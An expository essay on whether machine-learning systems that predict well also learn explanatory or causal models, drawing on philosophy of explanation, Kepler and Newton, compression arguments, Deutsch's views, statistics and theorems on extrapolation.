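# Whether learning systems that predict well acquire explanatory models, and what that means for extrapolation beyond training

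## Prediction, explanation and extrapolation

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs predict the weather, the folded shapes of proteins and the next word of a text, often very accurately. Their accuracy doesn't settle an old question in the philosophy of science, which is whether a system that predicts what will happen also represents why it happens. The answer matters most when conditions change, because a system that has learned only past regularities can fail as soon as they stop holding. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think that current systems have this weakness, since they map inputs to outputs, rely on accidental correlations and fail when the data shift. Others think that a system that predicts well enough will also represent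 why things happen. Both sides use terms that ordinary speech often treats as interchangeable, so this section defines them first.

### Training, testing and what a test measures

A learning system is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step of training, the system takes an example, such as yesterday's pressure readings and today's rainfall, and computes a forecast from the inputs. It then compares the forecast with the recorded outcome and shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training produces a predictive model, which is anything that maps inputs to forecasts, regardless of what it represents internally. A prediction is one such forecast, whether about the future or another case the system has not seen.

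A small error on the training examples may reflect nothing more than memorisation, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. Suppose that cases arise according to a distribution P, which is a range of possible cases with a frequency for each, and that the training and test examples are independent draws from P. The average error on the test examples then estimates

R_P(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

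where f is the model, x the input, y the true outcome and L the size of the error. The more test examples, the tighter the estimate. This is a real guarantee, and it requires no assumption about how f works. It also covers further draws from P and nothing else.

Extrapolation, or out-of-distribution generalisation, is prediction for cases outside the training distribution P. The relevant error is R_Q, the error under a different distribution Q. If Q only changes the frequencies of cases that occur under P, and no case is more than w times as common under Q as under P, then R_Q is at most w times R_P. This bound no longer holds if Q contains cases that never occur under P. Two models that agree on every case P can produce have the same R_P, and no amount of data from P can distinguish them, but their predictions on other cases can differ by any amount.

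A doctored law of physics in Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, shows how bad this can get. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop in metres to its duration in seconds: h = 4.9t². Now suppose that every drop on record, for training and testing alike, was from 1, 2 or 3 metres, and consider the rival rule

h + (h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3) = 4.9t².

At each of the three heights the product is zero, so the two rules agree and both get perfect test scores. For a drop from 10 metres, Galileo's law gives 1.4 seconds and the rival gives 10.2. The rival is also wrong between the recorded heights, though its errors there are smaller. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that such a law explains nothing, since any curve that swings widely enough will hit the right values somewhere.

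The three heights alone give no reason to prefer Galileo's rule. A learner settles on that rule because of its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some ways of going beyond its data over others. The bias may favour short formulas, smooth curves, or whatever a particular kind of network reaches soonest in training. Every learner needs such a bias, because without one it would have no reason to forecast one value rather than another for a fourth height. The test score does not measure whether the bias suits the world outside the data.

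### Accounts of explanation

Modern discussion of explanation starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which treated an explanation as a deduction, a view that would leave little difference between explaining and predicting. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column first drops, then rises. The explanation deduces this from particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, with hot water around it) and general laws (glass and mercury expand when warmed, mercury much more than glass, and heat takes time to get through the tube). Hempel and Oppenheim required that the conclusion follow logically from the premises, that the derivation need its laws, and that the premises be both testable and true.

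They added that scientific prediction has the same form as explanation. The argument about the mercury is an explanation if someone gives it after the mercury has moved, and a prediction if they give it before. On this view, a system that derived its forecasts from true general laws would also be producing explanations.

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the dispute that followed, the philosopher Wesley Salmon divides the claim into two, as Hempel himself later did. The first part is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The second part faces serious counterexamples. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading allows a sound forecast of a storm but does not explain it, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the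 moon but had no explanation of them. Deduction can also run from effect to cause. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and can deduce the height from the shadow and the angle just as rigorously, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

An explanation may not predict what it explains when chance is involved. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and in only about a quarter of them. The best forecast for any one such patient is that paresis will not develop, but if it does, the syphilis still explains it. A model can therefore be right about causes and have a modest record as a forecaster, which matters when test scores are used to measure understanding.

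James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, now one of the leading ones, starts from the difference between observing a quantity and changing it. An intervention on a quantity C changes C from outside and can affect a second quantity E only through C; a randomised experiment is the standard case. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but moving a lamp to stretch the shadow does not change the pole. On this account, an explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the electric field around a long straight charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the strength of the field, and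 also what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet.

Correlations alone do not settle what causes what, even with unlimited data. Woodward points out in the survey chapter *Explanation* that the statistics of the barometer case, where pressure drives both the needle and the storm, match those of a world in which the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm. A learner that knew the training distribution perfectly would still need experiments, background knowledge or its inductive bias to determine the direction of causation.

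Explanations on this account also vary in depth. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension, holds until the spring overstretches. Newton's law of gravitation holds across a vastly wider range and fails where the effects of general relativity become large. Covering more systems does not by itself make an explanation deeper. Galileo's law and Boyle's law of gases joined together apply to more systems than either law alone, but the combination adds nothing new about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Some critics ask what makes claims about unperformed interventions true, and interventionists have mostly declined to offer a metaphysical answer. Others object that the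 account will always favour the most microscopic description available, since more detail answers more what-if questions.

Other philosophers base explanation on mechanisms, which are organised parts whose interactions produce the effect. A randomised trial can establish that a drug cures a disease without showing how. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism must include, and some hold that leaving detail out can improve an explanation.

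Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher instead understood explanation as unification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Kitcher held that to explain is to derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, as Newton did when he covered both falling bodies and planets with one theory. The idea appeals to people who work on learning systems because it resembles data compression. Woodward objects that compression is possible without explanation. Knowing that an animal is a mammal lets us infer that it has a backbone, a heart and live young, and the same inference works for thousands of species, but the classification doesn't identify what causes any of these traits. Posner and colleagues try to combine unification with mechanism by describing explanation as finding the smallest collection of reusable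 mechanisms that explains the most observations. Their account then depends on whether the reusable parts are mechanisms or just convenient summaries, which can't be determined from the size of the collection.

### Explanatory models and world models

In the sense that matters for extrapolation, an explanatory model represents what produces the data, so it also gives what would happen if someone changed the conditions. This definition draws on Woodward because an experimenter can change a condition and check the model's answer, whereas there is no agreed way to score how well a network's parameters unify phenomena. The definition may not cover explanations that seem to cite no causes, such as Euler's proof that no walk crosses each bridge of Königsberg exactly once, which depends only on how the bridges connect. Invariance also comes in degrees, so a model can be explanatory about one change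 of conditions and useless about another. The question of whether a system has an explanatory model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes.

Machine learning researchers more often speak of "world models", a term they use to mean at least three things. A system trained on hourly weather records can serve as an example.

- It has a **map of states** if its internal activity encodes the present condition of the atmosphere. Researchers look for such a map with a probe, a simple model that they train to read a given quantity, such as air pressure, off the network's activity. Success shows that the information is there. The system may still base its forecasts on something else.
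- It has a **rule for transitions** if it can carry one hour's conditions forward to the next. Posner and colleagues use "world model" roughly in this sense, for systems that learn to forecast future states of an environment from observations.
- It has a **causal model** if it also gives the right result when somebody intervenes.

A transition rule on which a falling barometer needle leads to a storm can be correct for every hour on record and wrong when someone pushes the needle down. The distinction between predicting accurately and capturing causes is less sharp when the records include interventions. A robot that learns from the results of its own movements acquires a transition rule that is causal for those movements, but perhaps only for them.

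### A rule for planets and a heavier star

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Measure periods in years and distances in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance) and the rule is simply

T² = a³.

A rule can sometimes extrapolate correctly without explaining the data it was fitted to. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period in years as its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth-Sun distance, raised to the power 1.5. Kepler fitted it to data on six planets, and it includes no account of why planets move. It gives 1.88 years for Mars, at 1.524 units, and 11.9 years for Jupiter, at 5.20, and both match the observed periods. The farthest planet he knew was Saturn, at about 9.5 units. Uranus, which nobody recognised as a planet until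 1781, lies at 19.2 units and takes 84 years, as the law predicts. The law therefore held at twice the greatest distance in Kepler's data.

Now put a planet at 1 unit from a star of four solar masses. The fitted rule gives a period of one year. Newton's theory gives a different answer, and the derivation is short. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit around a star of much greater mass M, the star's pull, GMm/a², has to equal the force that holds the planet on its circle, 4π²ma/T². The planet's mass cancels, which leaves

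T² = 4π²a³ / GM.

In years, astronomical units and solar masses, this becomes T² = a³/M. With M = 4 and a = 1, T² = 1/4, so the planet's year lasts six months.

More data on the Sun's planets would not have helped determine k in the rule T² = a³Mᵏ. The planets all orbit the same star, so M, the star's mass in solar masses, is always 1, and every value of k fits the data equally well. Newton's value, −1, comes from a theory about what produces the motion. Hitchcock and Woodward say that perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another is to treat as a variable a condition that the other leaves in the background. Their example is Galileo's law, which assumes fixed values for the Earth's mass and radius. Newton's laws include these as variables, so only Newton's laws give the time of a fall on Mars. The physicist David Deutsch uses the term "reach" for an explanation's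 power to apply to cases it was not made to fit.

The fitted rule fails even within the solar system. Io orbits Jupiter at a distance of 0.0028 astronomical units, and the rule predicts an orbital period of about 80 minutes. Newton's formula accounts for Jupiter's mass, which is roughly a thousandth of the Sun's, and gives the observed period of 1.77 days.

A modeller could add stellar mass to the inputs, gather planets from many stars and let the learner find k = −1. The new rule would then be right about the heavier star. By Woodward's standard it would even explain the effect of changes in mass, provided it held when the mass really changed and did not merely track some other feature of heavy stars. It would still not cover two large planets that disturb each other's orbits, as Newton's theory does. A fitted rule with a suitable inductive bias may therefore do well when the new case differs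 in a quantity that varied in the data, but when the case differs in something that stayed constant throughout the data, the learner needs either luck or a model of how that constant affected the results. Experiments can test whether a neural network trained on orbits learns anything like Newton's law, and Posner and colleagues cite one in which networks predicted the trajectories accurately without acquiring the mechanics.

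### Systems that modify themselves

The same question arises for systems that modify themselves, which means making lasting changes to their own code, prompts (the written instructions a language model works from), memory or weights (the parameters of a neural network). Typically, the system proposes a change, runs the changed version on a set of tasks and keeps the change if the score rises. Suppose the score rises from 50 to 60 per cent. That figure measures performance on particular tasks in a particular run. Anyone who calls the change an improvement is also predicting that the gain will appear on new tasks, in a fresh run from the same starting point, or in later rounds, when the changed system works on its next change. The tasks used to select changes serve the same purpose as the three recorded heights in the free-fall example, and a change can fit their peculiarities as closely as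 the doctored law fits those drops. An explanation of the gain would identify which part of the change produced it and what conditions it depends on. An experimenter can look for one by intervening, for instance by undoing one part of the change, leaving the rest alone and measuring again. If most of the ten points came from a longer time limit on each task, there is little reason to expect them where the limit is fixed.

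## The arguments over whether good prediction requires explanation

A test score cannot show whether a system has an explanatory model, but there may be other reasons to expect one. The best known is that when a system with limited resources must predict many different things, representing what produces them may take fewer resources than storing the regularities one by one.

### Compression

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that doing this well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that a system can compress the statistics of text only by working out what in the world creates them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a system that predicts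 the writing should come to represent those too. He also argued that such a system could extrapolate, estimating to a decent degree what a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would do, even though no such person wrote any of its training data.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is a half and 10 bits when p is 1/1024. Language models train to make the sum of these numbers small. A fair accounting must also include the length of the model itself, since a model that simply contained the data would predict them perfectly. The minimum-description-length principle does this. As Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets it out, the learner chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

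L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down H, and L(D | H) is the number it then takes to state the data D.

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112, dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. There are 12,769 possible pairs. A learner that sees the answers to 60 per cent of them could store those answers in a table of about 52,000 bits. The rule fits into fewer than 100 bits of ordinary computer code, and it also gives the answers to the 5,108 pairs the learner has not seen.

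There is a theorem behind the preference for short rules. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a learner that has N candidate rules, one of them true, and finds a candidate that fits m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further cases from the same distribution, provided that

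m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

The proof is short. A candidate that is wrong more often than ε fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most N such candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below N(1 − ε)ᵐ. If the candidates are all the rules that can be written in 100 bits, about 7,600 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy with 99.9 per cent confidence.

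Some experiments also suggest this. In a 2023 talk, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Sutskever used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. A book chapter from the publisher Manning recounts one of his examples, a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether the review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do so. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured the complexity of networks during training by how far they could compress them. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their examples. It fell again in networks trained with a pressure towards simplicity, as they began to get unseen cases right. Networks trained without that pressure stayed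 complex and never generalised.

The weakness of the argument is that the shortest description of the data can leave out what matters elsewhere. In Kepler's data, every planet orbits the same star, so including the star's mass would lengthen the description without shortening the encoding of the data. The minimum-description-length principle therefore selects a rule that omits the mass and fails for planets orbiting a heavier star. Freeborn gives a more everyday example, an image classifier that relies on the background of a photograph because certain objects usually appear against certain backgrounds. The classifier has compressed its training data using a regularity that can fail in other photographs.

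A defender of the compression argument can answer that the data were too narrow. If the records also included Jupiter's moons and the small disturbances Jupiter causes in Saturn's orbit, recording Jupiter's mass would start to shorten the description, because one number would help to predict two kinds of motion. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on which quantities stay constant in the data, and nobody has a list of those for internet text.

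How short a hypothesis is also depends on the language used to describe it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why we believe that all emeralds are green rather than "grue", which in Aaronson's version means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both hypotheses. The second sounds more complicated, but it would be the simpler one in a language with a basic word for grue and none for green. Aaronson thinks the choice of language matters less as learning problems grow, because translating between two equally expressive languages usually lengthens a description by at most a constant factor. This argument helps when hypotheses differ greatly in length, but it doesn't help much when they differ by only a few bits, as the two about emeralds do.

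Even when a short rule exists and is the right one, training may not find it. Aaronson points out that for some kinds of rule, such as the grammars of certain simple artificial languages, any efficient way of finding a rule that fits the examples would also break RSA, a widely used encryption system. Sutskever has become more cautious about what training achieves. In November 2025 he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). This is compatible with his earlier view, which was about models that predict well enough, but it suggests that the models of 2025 did not yet predict that well.

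### Conjecture and reach

David Deutsch denies that explanations come from data, however well a system compresses the data. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists invent theories to solve problems and then use observation to eliminate the false ones. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, gives the example of Anaxagoras, who proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns. A better summary of how points of light move across the sky would not have contained that idea.

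Deutsch adds that we can tell good conjectures from bad ones by how hard they are to vary. The Greeks attributed winter to the periodic sadness of the goddess Demeter. The story would work just as well with another god or another mood, and the Greeks could have adjusted it if the seasons had been different. The modern explanation uses the tilt of the Earth's axis. Given the tilt, geometry determines how sunlight falls on each hemisphere, so the theory implies that July is winter in Australia even if its inventor had never been there. Deutsch connects being hard to vary with reach because, if every detail of an explanation is needed, nobody can adjust it to suit a new case, so its prediction there is definite.

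An explanation can be simple but easy to vary. "Demeter did it" is very simple, as Deutsch notes. Elton also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks simplicity can harm extrapolation because a model reduced to what its training data require may lack information it needs in new situations. Kepler's rule, for example, omits the star's mass.

Elton tries to make the test measurable. By internal variability he means how far one can change a model while keeping its predictions the same, which he proposes to measure by the size of the set of models that predict about equally well. By external variability he means how much one must change a model to fit new data from outside the training distribution. He admits that these measures require a restricted class of alternatives, because enough additions and subtractions can turn any explanation into any other. The result then depends heavily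 on the choice of class, as it does on the choice of language in the emerald example. Being hard to vary also doesn't guarantee that a theory will extrapolate correctly. Newton's theory of gravity is very hard to vary and is wrong about strong gravitational fields, while Kepler's fitted rule also held for Uranus.

Aaronson, who proves theorems about learning, agrees with Deutsch about what the existing theory lacks. The theorem about N candidate rules belongs to the standard account of predictive learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. PAC learning assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. He says it describes a student cramming for an exam with last year's problems, not an Einstein predicting phenomena unlike anything yet observed. He calls it an outstanding open problem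 to find a theory that "is to explanation as the PAC model is to prediction". The progress he mentions comes from work that lets the learner run experiments, such as setting values inside an unknown circuit and observing the output.

Deutsch applied his view to language models in Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He likes them, but he called their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to artificial general intelligence, a program that could create explanations as people do. He thinks the sign of progress towards such a program would be a theory of what general intelligence is, from which someone could then write the program, rather than anything a machine did. He told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, much the same when Altman proposed a test for a future model. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general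 intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch replied that scientists do not get their theories out of data, but start from a problem, guess what might explain it, and then criticise and test the guess.

Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, raised the obvious objection in the Sana interview. If a model's output looks like ours, he argued, it is simpler to assume that the model does what we do than that its makers stumbled on a second way of getting the same result, given that neural networks loosely copy neurons. Deutsch denied that the outputs are alike. He said that much of what people do, such as adding 357 to 753 in their heads, creates no knowledge, so a machine that matches us at it shows little. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps conjecturing while working on it. Deutsch does not think that brains have any special hardware,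 and he accepts that an ordinary computer could run the right program. His claim that fitting data will not produce that program is therefore about what training can find, and it is open to evidence. Elton's prediction that certain forms of extrapolation will always be out of reach for deep learning is also open to evidence, and he made it in 2020, when the systems were much weaker.

A more constructive reply is to train a network to guess and criticise. In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a puzzle world of 117,649 possible rows of coloured shapes, with about 25,000 possible secret rules such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid". The learner first sees up to 1,438 rules, written in a language it doesn't know, with examples of rows that obey and break them. It then gets 32 labelled rows for a new rule and has to label 1,176 more. Ordinary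 networks went straight from the examples to the labels. Norelli and colleagues' design, which follows Popper, treats a written rule as a hypothesis to accept or reject as a whole. It was better at discovering the new rules than ordinary networks of similar size. They score the rule separately from the labels, because a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on 99 per cent of rows would still get 99 per cent of the labels right.

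Both halves of the winning system learned by fitting data, which counts against any unqualified claim that fitting can't lead to conjecture. Deutsch could answer that the system didn't have to do the hard part, which is to invent a concept, as Anaxagoras did. The puzzle guarantees that each secret rule can be stated in the language the system is given.

### Prediction as a separate aim

Many statisticians would say that the dispute so far confuses two aims, explaining and predicting. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), criticised colleagues who assumed a simple process behind their data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions about nature. He argued that if the assumed process is a poor match, those conclusions describe the model rather than nature. He preferred to treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how accurately it predicts. Galit Shmueli,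 in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), argued that the two aims require different choices at nearly every stage of an analysis, and that the model closest to the truth may not be the best predictor.

That last point sounds paradoxical, but a small calculation shows how it happens. Suppose that

y = bx + e,

where x is a real cause of y with mean zero and variance v, and e is random noise with variance σ². A modeller who includes x has to estimate b from n cases. The estimate will miss the true b by a random amount whose variance is about σ²/(nv), so the expected squared error of a forecast is

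σ² + v × σ²/(nv) = σ² + σ²/n.

A modeller who leaves x out always forecasts zero, and has an expected squared error of σ² + b²v. Leaving out the real cause therefore gives better predictions whenever

b²v < σ²/n.

With b = 0.1, v = 1, σ² = 1 and n = 50, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.02. The false model has an error of 1.01 and the true model has an error of 1.02. The errors are equal at 100 cases, and beyond that the true model has the lower error.

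An explanation of the right form can extrapolate badly if its numbers are uncertain. Suppose x is set to 10, far outside its usual range. The false model now has an extra error of b² × 100 = 1. But the true model's mistake about b is also multiplied by 10, which with 50 cases gives an extra error of 100/50 = 2, so it still does worse on average. Only more data would help. With 1,000 cases, the true model's extra error falls to 0.1.

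Breiman and Shmueli are right that prediction doesn't require a true model, particularly when data are scarce and noisy. But predictions made without one can fail when someone intervenes. A forecaster who relies on a barometer, for example, may do very well until someone pushes the needle down.

### Building models from mechanisms

Posner and colleagues want to bring the two aims together again by changing what learning systems are made of. They call their proposal Mechanistic World Models. A mechanism, in their definition, is a function together with a statement of what types of variable it takes in and gives out. Gravity, for instance, takes two masses and a distance and gives a force. The system keeps a library of such mechanisms and explains a particular case by binding them to its variables, so that the same entry covers the Sun and Mars in one case and Jupiter and Io in another. Training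 would minimise a sum with three parts:

complexity of the library and its variables + cost of the bindings + total prediction error over all the systems observed.

The penalty for the bindings is lower when different systems reuse the same mechanisms. If this works, a change in conditions should affect only one or two entries in the library, and the model could recombine old mechanisms to handle a new system.

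The sum closely resembles the minimum-description-length formula, so someone like Sutskever could reply that ordinary training on enough varied data already pushes in the same direction. Posner and colleagues concede that scale alone might eventually produce some of the properties they want, but they think designing for them is more direct. They cite the networks that predicted orbits without acquiring the mechanics as a warning. They also point to "mixture of experts" models, large networks divided into specialised parts, only a few of which are active for any given input. The parts specialise in whatever reduces prediction error, which need not correspond to any mechanism in the world.

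As Posner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many representations fit the same observations equally well, so the proposal needs a suitable inductive bias for a learner to recover the right variables. They hope that a preference for a small number of reusable mechanisms will supply it. This assumes that the world works that way, and the preference for the rule without stellar mass shows how favouring simplicity can go wrong. Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind. DreamCoder, which builds up a library of reusable subroutines as it solves problems, needs neat symbolic inputs, and COMET, which learns modules for the behaviour of objects, only handles interactions between pairs. There are also no good benchmarks yet for checking whether a system has learned the real mechanisms.

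### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn thinks both camps are partly right. He says a system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions. First, it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable "bridge principles", such as the way the system encodes its inputs and reads off its outputs, connect the model to the target. Fourth, the system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. A tester can check for memorisation by changing details that should make no difference and seeing whether the predictions stay the same.

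He applies this to four small cases.

- **A torus.** A network with 4,481 parameters learned a number for each of 262,144 points in space, with the surface of a doughnut shape lying where the number is zero. The surface it reconstructed had exactly one hole, although no training example mentioned holes.
- **The orbit of Mars.** One network learned the planet's position in the sky directly from dates in Tycho Brahe's records. It could fill in positions between the observations but had no representation of the orbit. A second version, which Freeborn restricted to elliptical orbits in advance, arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, against modern values of about 0.093 and 687.
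- **Addition modulo 113.** A network memorised its training pairs, did badly on the others for a long time, and then quite suddenly got nearly all of them right. Its scores by then depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as the true rule does.
- **Othello.** A network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game came to encode the position of the discs. When they altered that encoding, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

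The cases are not equally convincing. The training points for the torus filled the whole region, so the network never had to extrapolate. A separate procedure extracted the surface, and Freeborn treats that procedure as part of the system in his main text but as the investigator's tool in a footnote. Under his fourth condition, whether the network understood anything about holes depends on which description is right. The second Mars network had most of Kepler's insight built in, as Freeborn admits.

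Freeborn draws the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis from these and other results. It holds that deep learning systems often acquire real but fragmented understanding. He describes five forms of fragmentation. The network's internal variables don't match the natural ones. The network uses many local rules where a few general principles would do. A small change in the input can switch it from one local rule to another and abruptly change its behaviour. It relies on cues that happen to work in the training data. It mixes up the underlying factors, so nobody can separate and reuse them. Freeborn compares such a model to what the philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory, a bundle of claims in which evidence for one doesn't support the others.

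His explanation for this is also a reply to the compression argument. A flexible network can fit its data with a patchwork, and step-by-step training tends to find one before it finds a general rule. Once the error is low, further training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise. The addition network did reorganise, but there was a simple rule to find, and its training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simpler solutions.

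Freeborn deliberately sets a low standard and leaves causal understanding for future work, so his positive verdict doesn't contradict Posner and colleagues' negative one. A system that forecasts storms from a barometer needle fails Freeborn's test if the tester pushes the needle, but may pass otherwise. Freeborn accepts that which changes to test depends on the tester's interests, so a system can have "understanding" in his sense with or without an explanatory model.

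### Where the positions part

The disagreement is only partly about words. Sutskever's original argument depends on training on varied data to arrive at compact representations of what produced the data, while Freeborn expects it to usually stop at a patchwork. Scores on familiar kinds of cases can't settle this, because they would be high either way. Looking inside networks whose subject has a known structure would help, as would changing conditions that were fixed in the training data.

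Deutsch and Sutskever disagree about whether a system that learns by fitting can produce an explanation that uses ideas absent from its training data. A single clear case would refute Deutsch's stronger statements. It may be hard to agree on one, because it requires showing that the idea was absent, and the largest training sets contain much of what people have written.

Posner and colleagues' proposal depends on whether a system with built-in mechanisms predicts better under changed conditions than one without, given the same data and computing power. Nobody has yet made this comparison at scale. The answer matters less to Breiman's followers as long as the cases they care about keep coming from the same distribution. How often that is true depends on the application and can't be inferred from a good test score.

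## What has been proved about world models and generalisation

A good test score does not guarantee good performance outside the training distribution, but mathematicians have proved some results about what extrapolation requires. One group of results shows that no learner extrapolates better than another unless its inductive bias suits the world. Another shows that an agent that can cope with enough different interventions, or enough different goals, must have a model of its environment, though each theorem defines what counts as a model.

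### No free lunch

Suppose there are eight possible cases, each with a true label of yes or no, and a learner has seen the labels of five. The other three can have any of eight combinations of labels. Whatever the learner guesses, one combination makes all three guesses right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Averaged over the eight combinations, any learner therefore gets half of the unseen cases right, including one that guesses by tossing a coin.

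*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that when a learner sorts cases into two classes, its accuracy on unseen cases is exactly 50 per cent, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. The result also applies to a program that rewrites its own learning rule, because that program is still a learner.

The theorem also applies to methods of choosing between learners. Scientists often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of their data and keeping whichever learner predicts it best. Averaged over all possible labellings, keeping the learner that predicts the held-back data worst would do just as well on cases outside the data. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) therefore treats the preference for cross-validation as a bias towards some kinds of world. It also gives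 a formula for a learner's success, which multiplies how well the learner's guesses suit each possible target by how probable that target is and adds up the products, so a learner does well to the extent that it favours the targets that actually occur.

The usual reply is that the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings are noise. Fewer than one in a million of the ways to label 1,000 cases yes or no can be described in under 980 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general bias towards compressible problems is enough for one algorithm to succeed in every domain with some structure, without domain-specific knowledge. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that real problems share much of their structure and that the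 biases of neural networks suit it.

This reply needs an assumption of its own. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges David Hume's point that trusting induction because it has worked so far is circular. Even if the world has structure, as most people will accept, a bias towards simple rules may not suit a particular change of conditions, as Kepler's rule shows.

### Adapting to interventions

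Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with changes to the process that produces its data. They describe that process with a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of values of its direct causes. To predict the effect of forcing a variable to a certain value, one discards that variable's table and keeps the others. The network therefore gives the result of every intervention on its variables, which makes it an explanatory model in Woodward's sense.

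The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. The theorem has four main assumptions.

- The decision doesn't affect the environment. This covers forecasting and classification but not steering a robot.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so the agent can't succeed by doing the same thing everywhere.
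- The agent has low regret after every "local" intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. These can affect variables the agent never sees.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and it gets no further training.

If the regret is always zero, the agent's decisions determine every arrow and every probability among the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. The result holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced problems, such as those in which a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

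The proof looks for the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its mind. Take a skipper who gains 1 point by sailing on a calm day, loses 1 by sailing in a storm, and scores 0 by staying in harbour. If the chance of a storm is p, sailing is worth 1 − 2p on average. On an ordinary day the skipper's decision only reveals whether p is above or below a half. Now suppose an experimenter can cause a storm, and does so with probability q. The chance of a storm becomes

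q + (1 − q)p.

The experimenter raises q slowly from zero, and the skipper stops sailing at q = 0.375. At that point the chance of a storm must be 0.5, so p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

The same method detects causes. Suppose the experimenter also pushes the barometer's needle down, and the skipper knows this but can't see the needle. If the skipper still stops sailing at 0.375, the chance of a storm is still 0.2, so the needle doesn't cause storms. If pushing it had raised the chance to 0.4, an optimal skipper would have stopped at one sixth. The estimate is less precise when the skipper isn't optimal. A skipper with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch when the chance of a storm is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so a switch at 0.375 shows only that p is between 0.12 and 0.28.

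One could object that the premise already contains the conclusion, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention obviously knows what interventions do. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent only makes decisions about a single score, yet these decisions reveal the relations between all the hidden variables that influence it. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to work out low-regret decisions after any of these interventions. Their reply to the objection seems mathematically fair to me, but the proof still needs just as strong a premise.

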